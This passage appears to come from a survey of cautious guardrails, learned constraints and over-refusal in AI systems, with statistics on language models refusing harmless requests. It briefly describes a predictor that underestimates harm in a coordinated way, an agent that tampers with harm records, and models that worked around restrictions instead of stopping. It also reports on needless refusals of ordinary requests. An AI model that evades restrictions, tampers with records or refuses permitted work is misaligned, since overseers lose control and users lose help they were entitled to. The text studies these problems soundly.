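Later work concentrates on whether one can trust the guardrail itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains but has no goals, to check the actions of other AIs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, examine how such a predictor could become dangerous. It would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Their training method never rewards the predictor for the effects of its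 answers, so nothing in it directly favours that pattern. They prove that

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that the product of the two is small but haven't measured it for a real system. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor can miss it, just as the delivery robot's calculations left out the weight limit on the bridge.

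### Paralysis and the harm of doing nothing

Almost every action carries some risk, so a system that requires certainty that an action is safe does nothing. In experiments, the strictest guardrails in the explosion game blocked nearly everything, and the SafeLife agent stopped moving when the penalty was too strong. In the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and removed the chance to pursue any other goal, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task.

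Small risks accepted at each step can add up to a large risk over a whole task. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each has a 93 per cent chance of causing harm. Even at 1 per cent each, the total is 22 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to limit the risk of a whole task than the risk of each step.

A fixed limit also ignores the harm that inaction can do, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco showed. The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues partly addresses this by comparing the risks of giving and withholding an answer. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and answering leads to harm in 10 per cent of cases while withholding the answer leads to harm in 30 per cent. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 5 per cent would block the answer, but one that compares the two risks would allow it.

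Such comparisons need a sensible definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee itself. They suggest using "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but each new task would need its own baseline.

Cohen and Hutter's agent falls back on its mentor instead of doing nothing. This works if the mentor is competent and can respond in time, which is hard to arrange for a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute.

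### New situations and the choice of prior

An agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so if it is allowed to do only what someone has already demonstrated, it can do almost nothing. It has to decide which differences between situations matter, as CoCoRL does with its features, and it will be overconfident if it overlooks one that matters, such as a difference in weight.

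The results also depend heavily on the prior. In the delivery example with noisily optimal couriers and three trips along Y, a prior that gives X and Z a 10 per cent chance each of being forbidden leads to a posterior of 70 per cent for X alone, 16 per cent for nothing, 11 per cent for both and 2 per cent for Z alone. With $\alpha=0.2$, the Bayesian guardrail uses only the candidate that forbids X alone, so it lets the robot take Z. With $\alpha=0.1$, it also uses the candidate that forbids both, so it blocks Z. Neither setting gives a useful guarantee, because if both routes are forbidden, the true candidate has a prior of 1 per cent, and a 95 per cent guarantee then requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0005.

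Caution can still be valuable when evidence can't settle a question. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe two theories, one about when harm occurs and the other about when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. An agent that used only the more probable theory might learn that it can avoid "harm" by tampering with the records. A cautious guardrail considers both theories and blocks tampering if it is harmful under the first, but that theory still needs a reasonable prior probability.

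### Competition with less cautious systems

If one company's robots leave parcels at the depot and a rival's robots take Z, customers may go to the rival. How much this matters depends on how much reward caution sacrifices, which is sometimes very little. In a wider set of SafeLife tests, an agent with the side-effect penalty earned 98 per cent of the ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. In the explosion game, however, strong guarantees required giving up nearly all the reward.

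A pessimistic agent may eventually match its mentor, but that isn't enough in a competitive market, because its developer has to pay for the mentor's time from the start and a rival may already outperform any human mentor. Legally requiring caution from every company would reduce this disadvantage. Without such a requirement, developers have an incentive to keep reducing caution until customers stop complaining.

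### Over-refusal in language models

Language models face a similar choice many times a day, when they must answer or refuse requests that nobody anticipated. They can err by refusing a harmless request, which is over-restriction, or by helping with a harmful one, which is a violation.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models with downloadable weights. The study collected over 7 million answers to prompts from four safety benchmarks and used two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, as judges. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench, which contains many harmless requests that look risky.

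| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering harmful ones ($r=-0.03$). Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still answered many harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. A model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones needs less caution.

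In many of the mistaken refusals, the model seems to have reacted to words rather than to what the person wanted. Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for debatable content that focused on freedom of speech, and to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. This resembles a constraint learner with a missing feature, in that a model that can't represent the writer's intention well relies on the topic instead.

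Most of these models are small, and none is among today's leading systems, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The two judges also disagreed considerably about which answers were harmful, although they mostly agreed about refusals.

Making a model more cautious can still lead it to refuse more harmless requests, despite the lack of correlation between models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several training methods on the same underlying models, using 500 harmless requests and a standard set of harmful ones. One method, SafeChain, reduced mistaken refusals but gave little protection against harmful requests. Another, R2D, refused most harmful requests but also refused many more harmless ones. The paper's own method, which has the model decide whether a request is safe before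 it starts to reason, balanced the two better but still refused some harmless requests.

Companies also publish guidelines for cases where permission is unclear. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets some firm boundaries and lets the model use its judgement within them. This is closer to a minimal constraint set than to the tightest rule, because the model is allowed to do things nobody has explicitly approved.

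### How far the comparison with inferred constraints goes

The training examples for both language models and constraint learners fit many different rules, and those rules disagree about new cases. People who try to get harmful answers search for gaps in what a language model has learned, much as a planner searches for places that a learned constraint wrongly permits.

Language models have an advantage because their developers can include harmful requests in the training data, along with the refusals they want, whereas the couriers' records contain no known violations. Refusing is also nearly always possible and usually does less harm than stopping a car in traffic, though it can still harm someone who urgently needs medical advice.

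Other differences make the methods hard to transfer. Ordinary training produces a single model, without a version space or a posterior over rules, so a cautious decision rule has no set of candidates to work from. HC-RLHF, for example, limits average harm with one learned cost model. The same words can also be acceptable from one person and dangerous from another, and the model often can't identify who is asking.

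The largest difference appears when models act on their own. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Inferring hidden rules can't fix this alone. A delivery robot that finds a barrier across X can tell that X is closed without computing a posterior, but it also has to treat the barrier as a reason to stop rather than an obstacle to get around.
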